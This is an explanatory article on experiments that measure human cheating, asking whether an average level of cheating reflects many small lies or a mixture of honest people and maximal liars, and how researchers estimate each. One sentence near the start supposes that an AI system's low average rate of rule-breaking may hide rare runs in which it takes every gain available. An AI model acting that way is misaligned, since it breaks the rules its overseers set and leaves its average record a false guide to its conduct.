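# Whether "most people cheat a little" describes individuals or a mixture of honest people, partial liars and maximal liars

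## What an average level of cheating does not tell us

Experiments on dishonesty let people earn money by misreporting something only they have seen, such as a test score or the roll of a die. Psychologists and economists use them to study situations like tax evasion, where a false report pays and nobody can easily check it. Groups in these experiments usually claim more than honest reporting would give them, but much less than they could. Popular accounts conclude from this that most people cheat a little.

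"Most people cheat a little" is a claim about individuals, and a group's average alone cannot establish it. A group can take a third of the extra money on offer because every member cheats a little, or because many members are honest and a few take everything. The second group is a mixture, meaning a population of distinct types whose average may describe none of its members. Similarly, an AI system's low average rate of rule-breaking may come from rare runs in which it takes every gain available.

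### The matrix task

The best-known source of the claim is *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, a 2008 paper by Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely. In its first experiment, 229 participants had four minutes to work on twenty matrices, which were small grids of numbers. In each one they looked for two numbers that add up to 10, such as 3.81 and 6.19. Half of the matrices had no solution, but the participants were not told this. Two participants drawn at random would receive $10 for every matrix they reported solving.

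Half of the participants handed in their worksheets, so the researchers could count the correct answers. The others tore out the worksheet, kept it, and wrote only a total on a separate page. Before the task, some people in each half had listed ten books they had read in high school, and the rest had listed as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember.

Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) give the original figures in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*. Among those who had listed books, people who kept their worksheets claimed to have solved 4.22 matrices on average, against 3.06 for people who handed them in. Someone who had solved three could have claimed seventeen more, so the average gap of 1.16 was roughly 7 per cent of the possible over-claim. Among those who had listed the Commandments, the averages were 2.77 and 3.12 respectively, which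 shows no over-reporting. In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) describe a further test from the same research, in which participants marked their own answer sheets. The average over-report was about 10 per cent, and nobody claimed to have solved everything.

Mazar, Amir and Ariely explained the pattern by self-image. In their account, people want the money but also want to keep thinking of themselves as honest, so they cheat only as much as they can without having to revise that opinion.

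The explanation may be right, but an average gap of 1.16 is weak evidence for it. The same gap would appear if everyone added about one matrix or if one participant in ten added eleven or twelve. Nobody claimed all twenty, but that does little to distinguish the two cases, because someone who solved three and claims twelve has lied on a large scale while avoiding a total that nobody would believe. The researchers also cannot identify individual liars, because honest scores vary with skill and someone who reports eight may be good at sums.

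### What the replication found

Ten years later, 25 laboratories repeated the first experiment under a preregistered protocol that the original authors had approved. The main analysis covered 4,674 of the 5,786 students who provided usable data, drawn from the 19 laboratories that met the entry conditions or had an approved exception. The effect of the moral reminder did not reappear. Among participants who could cheat, those who listed the Commandments reported solving an average of 0.11 more matrices than those who listed books, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.31. In the original experiment, they had reported 1.45 fewer.

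A less famous part of the replication matters more for the question of who cheats and by how much. Verschuere and colleagues also found that, among people who had listed books, those who could keep their worksheets reported solving 0.15 more matrices than those who could not, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.34, which is compatible with no cheating.

The original experiment used a different comparison, between self-reported totals from people who kept their worksheets and researcher-verified totals from people who handed theirs in. When Verschuere and colleagues did the same with data from all 25 laboratories, the gap rose to 0.56 matrices (interval 0.35 to 0.77). The replication therefore recovered about half of the original over-reporting, or hardly any of it, depending on the measure. The larger figure is hard to interpret because forgetting to circle both numbers of an honestly found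 pair would alone create a difference between the groups. The pair would count in a self-report but not in a verified total.

In the like-for-like comparison of self-reports, only participants who had just listed the Commandments over-reported by an amount whose interval excludes zero (0.24 matrices, interval 0.03 to 0.44). The lower bound is close to zero and the effect is small, but the effect is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

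Amir, Mazar and Ariely (2018) published a response, *Replicating the Effect of the Accessibility of Moral Standards on Dishonesty*. Verschuere and colleagues discuss two differences between the experiments. The original took place more than ten years earlier at an elite university, where students may have judged the rewards and the risk of getting caught differently. The replication also used different tasks before the matrices because nobody had kept a record of the original ones, though neither team saw a reason to expect the new tasks to interfere. The first point is reasonable, since students in the replication may have cheated less to begin with if they thought detection more likely, leaving little cheating for a reminder to reduce. But if the amount of cheating depends on who the students are and how they judge the risk, the matrix task is weaker evidence about people in general. FORRT's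 entry on *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, in an online atlas of replications, lists this one attempt and records it as failed.

The matrix task shows less cheating than its reputation suggests. It also measures cheating as a difference between two group averages, which cannot reveal how the cheating is distributed across people. The idea that people cheat within the limits of their self-image could still be true.

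### The private die-roll task

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi designed a simpler task that removes one of these difficulties. They ran it at the end of other laboratory sessions in Zurich, and it took less than ten minutes. With the experimenters out of the room, each participant rolled a six-sided die unseen and typed in the number. A report of 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs, each worth about 80 US cents at the time, and a 6 paid nothing. Participants were invited to roll again to check that the die was fair, but only the first roll counted.

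Researchers cannot detect any individual lie in this design. A report of 5 may be a lucky roll, and by the time anyone looks, the die may show the result of a later throw. But the researchers know how honest reports would be distributed. Each payoff from 0 to 5 would appear in one sixth of cases, and the average would be 2.5. The matrix task needed a second group of participants to provide this baseline, which led to measurement problems, but here the baseline follows from the probabilities of a die roll.

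Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg (2016) describe the task in general form in *Lies in Disguise*, a theoretical paper that deliberately reuses the earlier title. Only the participant sees a randomly drawn number *x* between 0 and *n*, with all values equally likely. The participant then reports any number *y* in the same range and earns *T* times *y*. In the Zurich experiment, *n* is 5 and *T* is one franc.

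An honest participant reports *y* = *x* even when a higher number would pay more. A partial lie is a report above the true roll but below the top payoff, so that *x* < *y* < 5. A maximal lie is a report of 5 by someone who rolled less. "Maximal" describes the number reported, so a person who rolled 4 and reports 5 has told a maximal lie, even though it gains them only one franc and they had no partial lie available. A person who rolled 5 had nothing to gain by lying, so their truthful report doesn't show what they would have done with a 2.

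Economists also distinguish two ways cheating can grow: more people can lie (the extensive margin), or those who lie can tell bigger lies (the intensive margin). The average gain from lying is the share of people who lie multiplied by the average size of their lies, so many different combinations give the same average.

### Three populations with one average

Verschuere and colleagues cite a 2014 die-roll study by Halevy, Shalvi and Verschuere to illustrate the idea that people permit themselves small amounts of cheating. Higher rolls paid more, and the average report was 3.63, against 3.50 for honest reports and a maximum of 6. That average could mean that most people cheated a little, but it would also be 3.63 if 95 people in 100 were honest and the other five always reported a six, in which case nobody habitually cheated a little.

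A worked example with the payoffs of the Zurich task brings out the full range of possibilities. Take three large populations.

In population A, everyone reports one more than they rolled, except those who rolled 5, which is already the maximum. The rolls 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 become reports of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5, which average 20/6, or 3.33.

In population B, two thirds of people are honest and one third report 5 whatever they rolled. Honest people average 2.5, so the population averages (2/3 × 2.5) + (1/3 × 5), which is again 3.33.

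In population C, half of the people are honest. The other half report 4 whenever they roll less than 4, and otherwise tell the truth. The liars average (5 × 4 + 5)/6, or 4.17, and the honest half average 2.5, so the population as a whole averages 3.33.

| Reported payoff | Everyone honest | A: everyone adds one | B: one third always report 5 | C: half raise low rolls to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 0% | 11.1% | 8.3% |
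| 1 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 11.1% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 11.1% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 11.1% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 11.1% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 44.4% | 16.7% |
| Average report | 2.5 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| People who lied | 0% | 83.3% | 27.8% | 33.3% |
| Average size of a lie | – | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |

In each population, people gained a third of the extra money that lying could bring, 0.83 francs out of a possible 2.5. "Most people cheat a little" is true of A. In B, both "most" and "a little" are wrong, since most people told the truth and those who lied gained three francs on average. Most people in C also told the truth, and the liars gained a good deal without claiming the top payoff.

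The histograms differ even though the averages agree. A single report of 0 rules out the strict form of A, in which nobody would report 0. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi explain why the bar at 4 is also informative. If people raise their rolls by a fixed amount, each number below the top can result from at most one roll, so its share cannot exceed one sixth. Someone who adds one, for example, reports 3 only after rolling a 2, and 4 only after rolling a 3. Including honest people and maximal liars cannot raise the share above one sixth, since neither group reports a middle number more often than that. So if more than one sixth of reports are 4, some people must be aiming for 4 itself.

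Simple assumptions about motives lead to different populations. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg first consider a person who feels worse the more they cheat. If the discomfort grows in proportion to the money, the person either minds each stolen franc more than they enjoy it and is honest, or minds it less and always reports the top number. A group containing some people of each kind is population B. If the discomfort grows faster than the money, each person exaggerates only by a certain amount, as in population A. In the paper's numerical example, the person reports two numbers too high when each number is worth one franc and one too high when each is worth two, so they steal two francs either way. Raising the stakes would thus make people with the second kind of discomfort exaggerate by fewer numbers, but would not change what people with the first kind report.

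Their main model concerns a person who does not mind cheating itself but dislikes being suspected of it, and dislikes it more the larger the suspected amount. This model can also produce a pattern close to population A, which they call "one-upmanship", in which people who rolled less than the top sometimes tell the truth and sometimes add exactly one. This requires an extreme sensitivity to suspicion. In the Zurich task, one franc of suspected cheating would have to bother a person more than gaining ten francs would please them. At any sensitivity above two, honest reports, partial lies and maximal lies can occur together in the model, as experimenters usually observe.

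Everyone in that model has the same preferences, yet the same person who rolled a 1 might report 1, 4 or 5, so three kinds of report do not have to come from three kinds of people. A histogram of reports rules out many populations that would produce the same average, but with only one report from each person, it cannot show whether someone who lied maximally today would be honest tomorrow.

### Why the difference matters

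Someone who wants to reduce cheating needs to know which population they are dealing with. A reminder might make people too uncomfortable to add one to their roll but have no effect on anyone who has already decided to claim the maximum. It would lower the average in population A from 3.33 to the honest 2.5 and change nothing in population B. Excluding the people who always report 5 would end the cheating in B but have no effect in A, where no one always reports 5.

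Audits raise the same problem. An inspector with limited time might examine only the claims of 5, because the largest claims seem the most suspicious. In population B, five out of every eight such claims would be false. In population A, half would be false, but each false claim would gain the liar only one franc, and most of the lies would be among the reports of 1 to 4. In population C, every claim of 5 would be true, and the inspector might well conclude that the group was honest, even though two thirds of the people reporting 4 had lied.

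## Estimating the shares of honest, partial and maximal liars from one private report each

In the Zurich die-roll task, 389 people took part for the first time under the standard rules. Payoffs of 0 to 5 made up 6.4, 7.2, 11.6, 12.6, 27.2 and 35.0 per cent of their reports. If everyone had reported honestly, each payoff would have made up about 16.7 per cent. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi used these percentages to estimate how many participants were honest and how many would claim the maximum whatever they rolled.

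### From the histogram to the shares

The estimate of the honest share comes from the 6.4 per cent of people who reported a payoff of 0. If nobody lies to their own disadvantage, all of them must have rolled the number that pays 0 and told the truth. An honest person rolls that number one time in six, so the honest share is six times 6.4 per cent, or about 39 per cent.

The estimate of the share of maximal liars comes from the reports of 5, which 35 per cent of participants made. About 16.7 per cent would have rolled a 5 and had no reason to report anything else, so the other 18.3 per cent lied. But people who always report 5 are telling the truth one time in six, so the false reports come from only five sixths of them. Multiplying 18.3 by 6/5 puts the share of maximal liars at 22 per cent. This is a maximum, because some people who falsely reported 5 would not have done so after every roll.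 Someone who always adds one, for example, reports 5 only after rolling a 4 or a 5.

The share of participants who reported a 4 exceeds one sixth by 10.6 percentage points, so at least one participant in ten told a partial lie. The surplus appeared again in almost every variation Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tried, including one with tripled stakes and one in which lying took money from another participant.

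These percentages depend on small numbers of people. Only 25 participants reported 0, so a standard 95 per cent interval for the honest share runs from roughly 25 to 55 per cent. The interval for maximal liars runs from roughly 16 to 28 per cent. In the sessions that tested higher stakes, 2 of the 79 people with normal stakes reported 0, as did 9 of the 80 with tripled stakes. The formula would put the honest share at 15 per cent with normal stakes and 68 per cent with tripled stakes, although the two sets of reports did not differ reliably overall.

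### Two figures for partial liars

If 39 per cent of participants were honest and 22 per cent were maximal liars, 39 per cent remain. But the introduction to the 2012 version of the paper gives the share of partial liars as "another 20%", without a derivation. That would leave about a fifth of participants in none of the three groups.

The remaining 39 per cent are people who would neither tell the truth after every roll nor claim 5 after every roll. This figure describes what people were prepared to do, and not all of them lied in the experiment. One in six would have rolled a 5 and reported it truthfully, and others may have truthfully reported a 4.

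The 20 per cent may instead be an estimate of how many people visibly stopped short of the maximum. Honest people who rolled a 4 would account for 6.4 per cent of all reports, and maximal liars never report 4. That leaves 20.8 per cent of participants who reported 4 and belong to neither group, though some of them had rolled a 4.

The number of partial lies is harder to estimate. Assuming 39 per cent of people were honest whatever they rolled, between 11 and 33 per cent of participants told a partial lie. The share is 11 per cent if every report of 1 to 3 was true and everyone who rolled a 4 reported it, and 33 per cent if nobody outside the honest group told the truth about a roll below 5.

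### What the estimates assume

The estimate of the honest share is too high if some people reported 0 after rolling something better. If five of the 25 reports of 0 were false, the estimate would fall from 39 to 31 per cent. A person might under-report to avoid suspicion, and Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg describe a version of their model in which people often do. Under-reporting seems to be rare in practice. Garbarino, Slonim and Villeval (2018), in *A Method to Estimate Mean Lying Rates and Their Full Distribution*, asked about it with two research teams that could observe the true outcomes. One team had seen no under-reporting, and the other, which used a die that secretly transmitted each roll, had seen it in 9 of 2,880 cases.

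The estimate of maximal liars assumes that everyone who rolled a 5 reported it. If some of them reported 4 to avoid looking greedy, more of the reported 5s were lies, and the share of maximal liars could exceed 22 per cent. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi looked for this motive by taking away the die and letting 34 people choose a payoff. Twenty-nine took 5 francs, four took 4 and one took 1, so 15 per cent turned down money they could have had without lying.

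This result does not show that honest people who roll a 5 under-report, because they would have to lie to claim less. It matters more for interpreting partial lies, since someone with no objection to lying may still report 4 because taking everything feels greedy. If the 61 per cent of participants outside the honest group chose 4 as often as people did without a die, they would account for about a third of the 4s beyond those expected from honest people. That fraction is very approximate because the comparison included only 34 people.

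Other partial liars may have wanted their reports to look honest. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi asked 41 people who had never done the task to guess how others had reported, and 25 of them did not expect 4 to be over-reported, so a 4 would look honest to them. But hiding the lie from the experimenters cannot be the main motive, because 24 per cent of participants still took 4 francs when they returned the rest of the money in sealed, anonymous envelopes.

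The formula's most important assumption is that everyone else was as honest as the people who rolled the worst number, the only group whose honesty it measures. Those people had the most to gain from lying. They also had a grievance, because they had rolled a 6, the highest number on the die, and it paid nothing. If people lie mainly after a bad roll, more than 39 per cent would have told the truth after an average one.

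### One histogram, several groups of people

Someone who would report a 3 honestly but turn a 0 into a 5 has no fixed type, because the roll determines whether they look like an honest participant or a maximal liar.

Suppose everyone in Zurich followed the same rule of this kind. They always tell the truth after rolling a 4 or 5. They lie 61 per cent of the time after a 0, 57 per cent after a 1, 31 per cent after a 2 and 24 per cent after a 3. When they lie, they claim 5 about 63 per cent of the time and 4 otherwise. If the rolls came out evenly, these identical people would reproduce the Zurich histogram, although the group contains no block of honest people or maximal liars.

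That rule produces the histogram with the fewest possible lies. Other groups could have produced the same six percentages with many more lies, again assuming even rolls and no under-reporting.

| | Fewest possible lies | Most lies if 39% are honest after any roll | Most lies with no such group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who lied | 29% | 51% | 77% |
| People who told a partial lie | 11% | 33% | 59% |
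| People who told a maximal lie | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Average gain from a lie, in francs | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

"Most people cheat a little" is a fair description of the group in the last column but a poor one of the group in the first. The last column fits the histogram, but it is hard to believe because everyone who rolled from 1 to 4 would have to lie while 39 per cent of those who rolled a 0 told the truth. Rejecting it therefore depends on a judgement about how people behave.

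In Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg's model, people dislike being suspected of cheating. Suppose every participant minds one franc of suspected cheating three times as much as they enjoy gaining a franc. In one solution of the model, the payoffs from 0 to 5 would then make up 1.8, 5.4, 10.7, 17.9, 26.8 and 37.5 per cent of reports. Compared with the Zurich figures, that is too few 0s and too many 3s, but the fit is close for a model in which everyone has identical preferences.

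### People who did the task twice

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi found that the 111 people who did the task more than once lied more on their second visit. The share who reported 4 or 5 rose from 52 to 77 per cent. For the second visit, the formulas gave 27 per cent honest people and 42 per cent maximal liars. For the first visit, they would give 70 and 18 per cent. Chance may explain part of the fall in the honest share, which is estimated from only 13 people who reported 0 the first time and five the second, but the rise in 4s and 5s was too large to be due to chance.

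When people report twice, their first reports can be used to check whether those who reported low payoffs the second time were honest, which a single histogram cannot show. Twenty-five people reported between 0 and 3 on their second visit. Their earlier reports were spread almost evenly, as honest reports would be, with 3, 5, 7, 3, 3 and 4 people at the payoffs from 0 to 5. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi conclude that these 25 were truly honest. They scale the number up to 37.5 out of 110 to include honest people who rolled a 4 or 5, which happens one time in three, and estimate that at least 35 per cent of people were honest (37.5/110 is 34 per cent).

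This is the best evidence in the Zurich data for a stable honest group, though several of the 25 people could be liars without upsetting the pattern. There is also evidence that some people changed type between visits, so a person's type on one visit is an uncertain guide to their type on the next. Of the 53 people who reported between 0 and 3 on their first visit, 66 per cent reported 4 or 5 on their second, twice what honest reporting would give. About half of the 53 were apparently willing to lie by then. Some of these may also have lied the first time, by turning a 0 into a 2 or 3, but probably not all of them did.

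### Hundreds of experiments

Two large meta-analyses appeared in 2019. In *Preferences for Truth-telling*, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond combined 429 versions of the die-roll and coin-flip tasks from 90 papers, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. They measured cheating on a scale where 0 is the average report expected if everyone is honest and 1 means everyone claims the maximum. The average was 0.234, so participants took a little under a quarter of the extra money they could have gained by lying. The first-time participants in Zurich scored 0.41, so they cheated more than most groups. The amount at stake ranged from a few cents to 50 dollars and made no visible difference to how much people cheated.

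In almost all the experiments with a six-sided die, more than one sixth of participants reported the second-highest payoff, so partial lying is not limited to Zurich students.

*The Truth About Lies*, by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, covered more kinds of task, adding the matrix task and a game in which a "sender" can profit by sending another participant a false message about which option pays better. It included 44,050 choices from 565 experiments according to the abstract, or 558 according to the methods section. The two meta-analyses draw on many of the same experiments, so their agreement on coins and dice is not independent confirmation.

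| Task | Share of the possible gain taken | Estimated share of liars |
|---|---|---|
| Sender–receiver game | 51% | 51% |
| Coin flip | 31% | 30% |
| Die roll | 30% | 52% |
| Matrix task | 17% | 48% |

The two columns nearly match for the sender–receiver game and the coin flip because a person in those tasks can only lie fully or not at all. In the other two tasks, a person can lie without claiming the maximum payoff, so Gerlach and colleagues had to estimate the share of liars separately.

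The die-roll and matrix tasks have about the same share of liars, but the lies are much larger with dice. Dividing the share of the possible gain that people took by the share who lied suggests that the average liar took about 58 per cent of that gain in die-roll tasks and 35 per cent in matrix tasks. One possible reason is that any roll of a die is believable, whereas a perfect score on the matrices is not. In 91 per cent of the matrix experiments, nobody solved all the matrices. Across experiments, people took more of the possible gain where more of them could have earned the top reward honestly, but the share of liars did not increase. The tasks also differ in other ways, and the matrix figure for liars may include honest people who miscounted.

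The difference between coins and dice may have two causes. People who lose a coin flip can only tell the truth or claim the whole prize, and some who would slightly overstate a die roll may stay honest when no smaller lie is available. The difference may also come from the estimator. For dice, Gerlach and colleagues use the Zurich method, which is based only on reports of the lowest payoff. They regard 52 per cent as an upper bound because people who saw the lowest outcome had the strongest temptation to lie. They also found signs of publication bias in almost every measure, and their corrections lower the estimate for coins further.

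### Lucky reports and the lying rate of a group

With a coin flip, the only unknown is how often people who see the losing side report the winning one. Suppose that heads wins and 60 of 100 people report it. About 50 people would have seen heads, so about 10 of the 60 lied. Those 10 are a fifth of the people who saw tails, so the best guess is that 20 per cent of the whole group are dishonest, including the half of them who saw heads and did not need to lie.

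If the chance of winning is *q* and a share *r* of people report a win, the dishonest share is (*r* − *q*)/(1 − *q*). Moshagen and Hilbig (2016) proposed a correction of this kind in *The statistical analysis of cheating paradigms*. Garbarino and colleagues describe it as identical to the usual formulas when both outcomes are equally likely. *Who lies?*, a later reanalysis of personality and cheating by Heck, Thielmann, Moshagen and Hilbig, covers 16 studies with 5,002 participants and distinguishes dishonest people from people who actually lied. If the chance of winning is one in six and 24 per cent of people are dishonest, only 20 per cent will lie, because the other 4 per cent will win anyway.

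The formula treats the number of true wins as known, but 100 coin flips seldom produce exactly 50 heads. Garbarino and colleagues tried to allow for this by taking every possible number of true heads, from none to the number reported, and calculating what share of the people who saw tails must have lied in each case. They then weighted each share by the probability of getting that many heads. For 60 reports of heads among 100 people, the weighted average is 19.6 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.4 to 33.7 per cent.

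In *True lies*, Hugh-Jones (2019) tested the method on simulated experiments with lying rates he had set. A 95 per cent interval should contain the true rate in 95 per cent of experiments, but the method's intervals did so in only 71 per cent. Conventional binomial intervals contained it in 94.4 per cent, and Bayesian intervals, which update a prior belief about the lying rate using the reports, did so in 95.5 per cent.

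Hugh-Jones traces the failure to two mistakes. If ten people out of ten report heads, the method concludes that 100 per cent of those who could lie did so, with an interval from 100 to 100. It also gives ten true heads the same probability, 1 in 1,024, that they had before anyone reported. But if the participants are honest, ten reports of heads mean that there really were ten heads, so the reports are evidence about the coins as well as the people. Garbarino and colleagues say in a footnote that Hugh-Jones had warned them the method could overestimate lying when samples were small and there was little lying.

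The other mistake is to estimate the share of people who lied among those who happened to see tails, when researchers usually want to know how likely participants are to lie if they see tails. If nine of the ten people saw heads and the tenth saw tails and lied, that share is 100 per cent, but it describes only one person.

Benndorf, Moellers and Normann used the earlier method on a die-roll task in which 57 of 98 people reported the best outcome, and obtained an interval of 45 to 54 per cent for the lying rate. With the correction, Hugh-Jones obtained 38 to 61 per cent, an interval more than twice as wide. He also found that a coin-flip experiment with 100 people has only a 21 per cent chance of detecting any dishonesty when the true lying rate is 10 per cent. A small experiment that finds no cheating may easily have missed a dishonest minority.

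### Uncertainty about a group and differences between its members

The "full distribution" in the title by Garbarino and colleagues is a distribution of possible values for one number, the lying rate of the group. An interval from 4 to 34 per cent means that the researchers don't know that rate precisely, not that some members lie 4 per cent of the time and others 34 per cent.

A person's cheat rate is the probability that they lie when the true outcome is the losing one. Hugh-Jones estimates the average cheat rate in a group and notes that this average can be interpreted in more than one way. If the average is 20 per cent in a coin-flip experiment where heads wins, everyone may lie one time in five after seeing tails, or one fifth of people may always lie after tails and the rest never. In a random sample from either population, each participant has a 60 per cent chance of reporting heads.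 With 10,000 participants instead of 100, the interval around the estimated average would narrow to roughly 18 to 22 per cent, but the reports still could not distinguish the two populations.

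## Estimating each person's cheating from many private reports

With a second coin flip from each participant, researchers can begin to tell these two populations apart. In the uniform population, where everyone has the same cheat rate, 36 per cent of people (0.6 × 0.6) report heads on both flips. In the split population, 40 per cent do, because a fifth always claim heads and another fifth are honest and flipped heads twice.

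Researchers would need more than a thousand people to tell 36 from 40 per cent reliably. More flips per person would make the difference much easier to detect.

### Forty flips per person

The formula for a group's dishonest share also works for one person's reports. With a fair coin, someone with cheat rate *d* reports a win with probability (1 + *d*)/2, so their estimated cheat rate is twice their reported share of wins, minus one. Someone who reports 30 wins in 40 flips has an estimated cheat rate of 0.5.

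| | Uniform: everyone cheats 20% of the time | Split: one in five always cheats |
|---|---|---|
| People reporting a win on one flip | 60% | 60% |
| Average wins reported in 40 flips | 24 | 24 |
| Standard deviation of wins | 3.1 | 8.5 |
| People reporting 40 wins | practically none | 20% |

In the uniform population, people's totals differ only by chance, and about 95 per cent fall between 18 and 30. In the split population, honest people's totals cluster around 20, the cheats all report 40, and almost nobody reports a total in the thirties. A single report of heads doesn't prove a lie, but an honest person would flip 40 heads in a row about once in a trillion attempts.

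The formula is less reliable for people whose totals are not extreme. About 4 per cent of honest people flip 26 or more heads and so get an estimated cheat rate of at least 0.3. Others flip fewer than 20 and get a negative estimate, such as −0.1 for 18 heads. Nobody can have a negative cheat rate, but researchers keep these estimates because replacing them with zero would make honest people look slightly dishonest on average.

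### Separating luck from differences between people

Harmon (2021), in *Measuring Individual Dishonesty Using (Repeated) Probabilistic Lying Games*, sets out what researchers must assume to treat such estimates as a measure of a person's dishonesty. A person's tendency to lie after a given outcome must stay the same from round to round. The outcomes must be random and unrelated to the person's honesty, and people must never lie to their own disadvantage. Participants must be a random sample of the population of interest and must not influence one another. To relate cheating to something else, such as a later donation to charity, researchers must also assume that winnings from the game don't affect the donation.

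Even under these assumptions, an estimate can miss the person's true cheat rate because they may get more or fewer heads than expected, or lie more or less often than usual. Someone with a cheat rate of 0.5 can expect 20 heads and 10 false reports in 40 flips. If they instead get 23 heads and lie 11 times, they report 34 wins, and their estimated cheat rate is 0.7.

These errors make people look more different than they are. In the uniform population, everyone has the same true cheat rate, but the estimates from 40 flips have a variance of 0.024. In the split population, the true rates have a variance of 0.16, and the estimates have a variance of 0.18.

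Harmon removes the excess by dividing each person's reports into two halves, estimating a cheat rate from each half, and calculating the covariance between the two estimates. For each person, researchers multiply the distance above or below the group's average in one half by the same figure for the other half, then average the products across people. Luck in the first 20 flips is unrelated to luck in the last 20, so in the uniform population the positive and negative products cancel out, and the covariance is zero. In the split population, the constant cheats are 0.8 above the average in both halves, so their product is 0.64. The honest people are typically 0.2 below it in both, and their products average 0.04. One fifth of 0.64 plus four fifths of 0.04 is 0.16, the true variance of the cheat rates.

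When the average cheat rate is 20 per cent, the largest possible variance in people's cheat rates is 0.16, which occurs only if everyone cheats either always or never. A covariance of 0.05 would mean that people differed but some cheated only some of the time.

The method also assumes that, apart from a person's general tendency to cheat, their lies in one half do not depend on their lies or luck in the other. Harmon allows for short-lived effects by leaving out some rounds between the halves. This would not help with someone who had decided to finish with 24 wins and lied in the second half only as often as they needed to reach that total. Nor would it help with someone who woke up that morning in a mood to cheat, who would look like a constant cheat in both halves even if they were honest the following week. Comparing two halves of one session cannot show whether differences between people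 last beyond that session, and people who returned to the Zurich experiment lied more on their second visit.

Luck also weakens the measured relationship between cheating and other behaviour. If researchers used a single flip from each member of the split population to predict something else about them, the relationship would appear only a sixth as strong as it is. With 40 flips each, it would appear about nine tenths as strong. Harmon shows that researchers with two estimates per person can correct for this by using one as a statistical instrument for the other.

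### What dice reports cannot separate

Dice allow lies of different sizes, so for dice Harmon measures dishonesty by the average misreport, which is how far a person's reports exceed their rolls on average. If the die pays its face value, subtracting 3.5 from a person's average report estimates their average misreport.

A person's average misreport cannot show whether they tell many small lies or a few large ones. As with populations A and B, a person who adds one to every roll below 6 and a person who claims a 6 a third of the time both gain an average of 0.83 per roll. Histograms of their reports would distinguish them, because in 42 rolls the second would almost certainly report a 1 at least once and the first never would.

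Harmon gives an example in which even the histograms match, comparing the person who adds one with someone who reports every 1 as a 6 and is otherwise honest.

| | Adds one | Turns every 1 into a 6 | Claims a 6 a third of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of 1 | 0% | 0% | 11.1% |
| Reports of 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 16.7% each | 16.7% each | 11.1% each |
| Reports of 6 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| Rolls followed by a lie | 83.3% | 16.7% | 27.8% |
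| Average size of a lie | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Average gain per roll | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The person who adds one lies five times as often as the person who changes only the 1s, but researchers could not tell them apart even with a million reports from each. Repeated reports help researchers estimate how much each person gains by cheating, but do not fully show how that person cheats.

As one remedy, Harmon suggests combining dice with a game like the coin flip, which measures only how often people lie. But people who exaggerate their die rolls a little may stay honest with a coin, so their coin reports may be a poor guide to how often they lie with dice. Recording the true rolls, for example with Bluetooth dice, would remove the ambiguity.

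### Danish students guessing dice rolls

Harmon had already used repeated reports to study whether honest people prefer to work in the public sector. For *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2018), Barfort, Harmon and two colleagues surveyed law, economics and political science students at the University of Copenhagen online. They invited 3,000 students and analysed the answers of 862. In each of 40 rounds, students thought of a number from 1 to 6, watched a die roll on the screen, and then reported the number they had thought of. They earned two kroner, about 33 US cents, each time the number they reported matched the roll.

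An honest student guesses correctly one time in six. Because lucky guesses are rarer than with a coin, they add less noise to the estimate, and the standard error of an honest student's estimated cheat rate over 40 rounds is 0.07 instead of the coin's 0.16.

Honest students would have averaged 6.7 correct guesses, but these students reported an average of 20.7. Of the students, 73 per cent reported ten or more, compared with the 12 per cent expected if everyone had been honest. One in six, or 143 students, claimed to have guessed correctly all 40 times.

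The average cheat rate was 42 per cent. After allowing for luck, Barfort and colleagues estimate that the standard deviation of students' cheat rates was 39 percentage points. It would have been zero if all the students had cheated equally often, and 49 points if each had cheated either always or never. The Danish students therefore differed a great deal without dividing neatly into honest people and constant cheats.

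Forty rounds produce only 41 possible totals, which is too few to determine the exact distribution of cheat rates. Barfort and colleagues therefore fitted several kinds of distribution and compared the results. Depending on the model, 14 to 17 per cent of students cheated less than 2 per cent of the time, and 17 to 23 per cent cheated more than 98 per cent of the time. One of the models sorts the students into seven groups:

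| Estimated cheat rate | Share of students |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 34% | 20% |
| 64% | 7% |
| 89% | 6% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 100% | 5% |

These groups are a statistical convenience, and a smooth curve with fewer parameters fits about as well. The split between the last two groups is especially uncertain, because over 40 rounds their members would differ by less than half a correct guess on average. In a similar model with eight groups, almost nobody is at exactly 100 per cent.

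Barfort and colleagues' estimates suggest that most of the students between the extremes were towards the honest end, although they describe these students as spread fairly evenly. Nearly half of all students had cheat rates of around 10 or 34 per cent, which means lying about three or eleven times in the 33 or so rounds they would have lost. "Cheats a little" reasonably describes someone who lies three times in 33, but it rather understates eleven lies. It also applies only to how often they lied, since every lie in this game claimed the full prize.

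The fitted distributions assume that each student's tendency to cheat was constant and that cheating in one round did not affect the next. The share of students who reported a win was roughly steady after the first round, although reports in the first round imply an average cheat rate of only about 32 per cent. The share could also have stayed steady if some students became more honest while others became less so.

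The students' charitable giving and job preferences are better evidence that the cheat rates reflect something about them beyond the game. Earlier in the survey, they could donate some or all of a 15-kroner gift to charity. Students who donated all of it had cheat rates about 24 percentage points lower than students who donated nothing. Students who ranked public administration among their two preferred kinds of job cheated 36 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others.

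### Indian students and nurses

The Danish study adapted a method that Hanna and Wang (2014) used in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*. They asked final-year students at seven universities in Bangalore, India, to roll a die 42 times in private and write down each result. Each point earned half a rupee. Honest reports would have totalled 147 points on average, and the most a student could claim was 252 points, worth 126 rupees (about $2.80).

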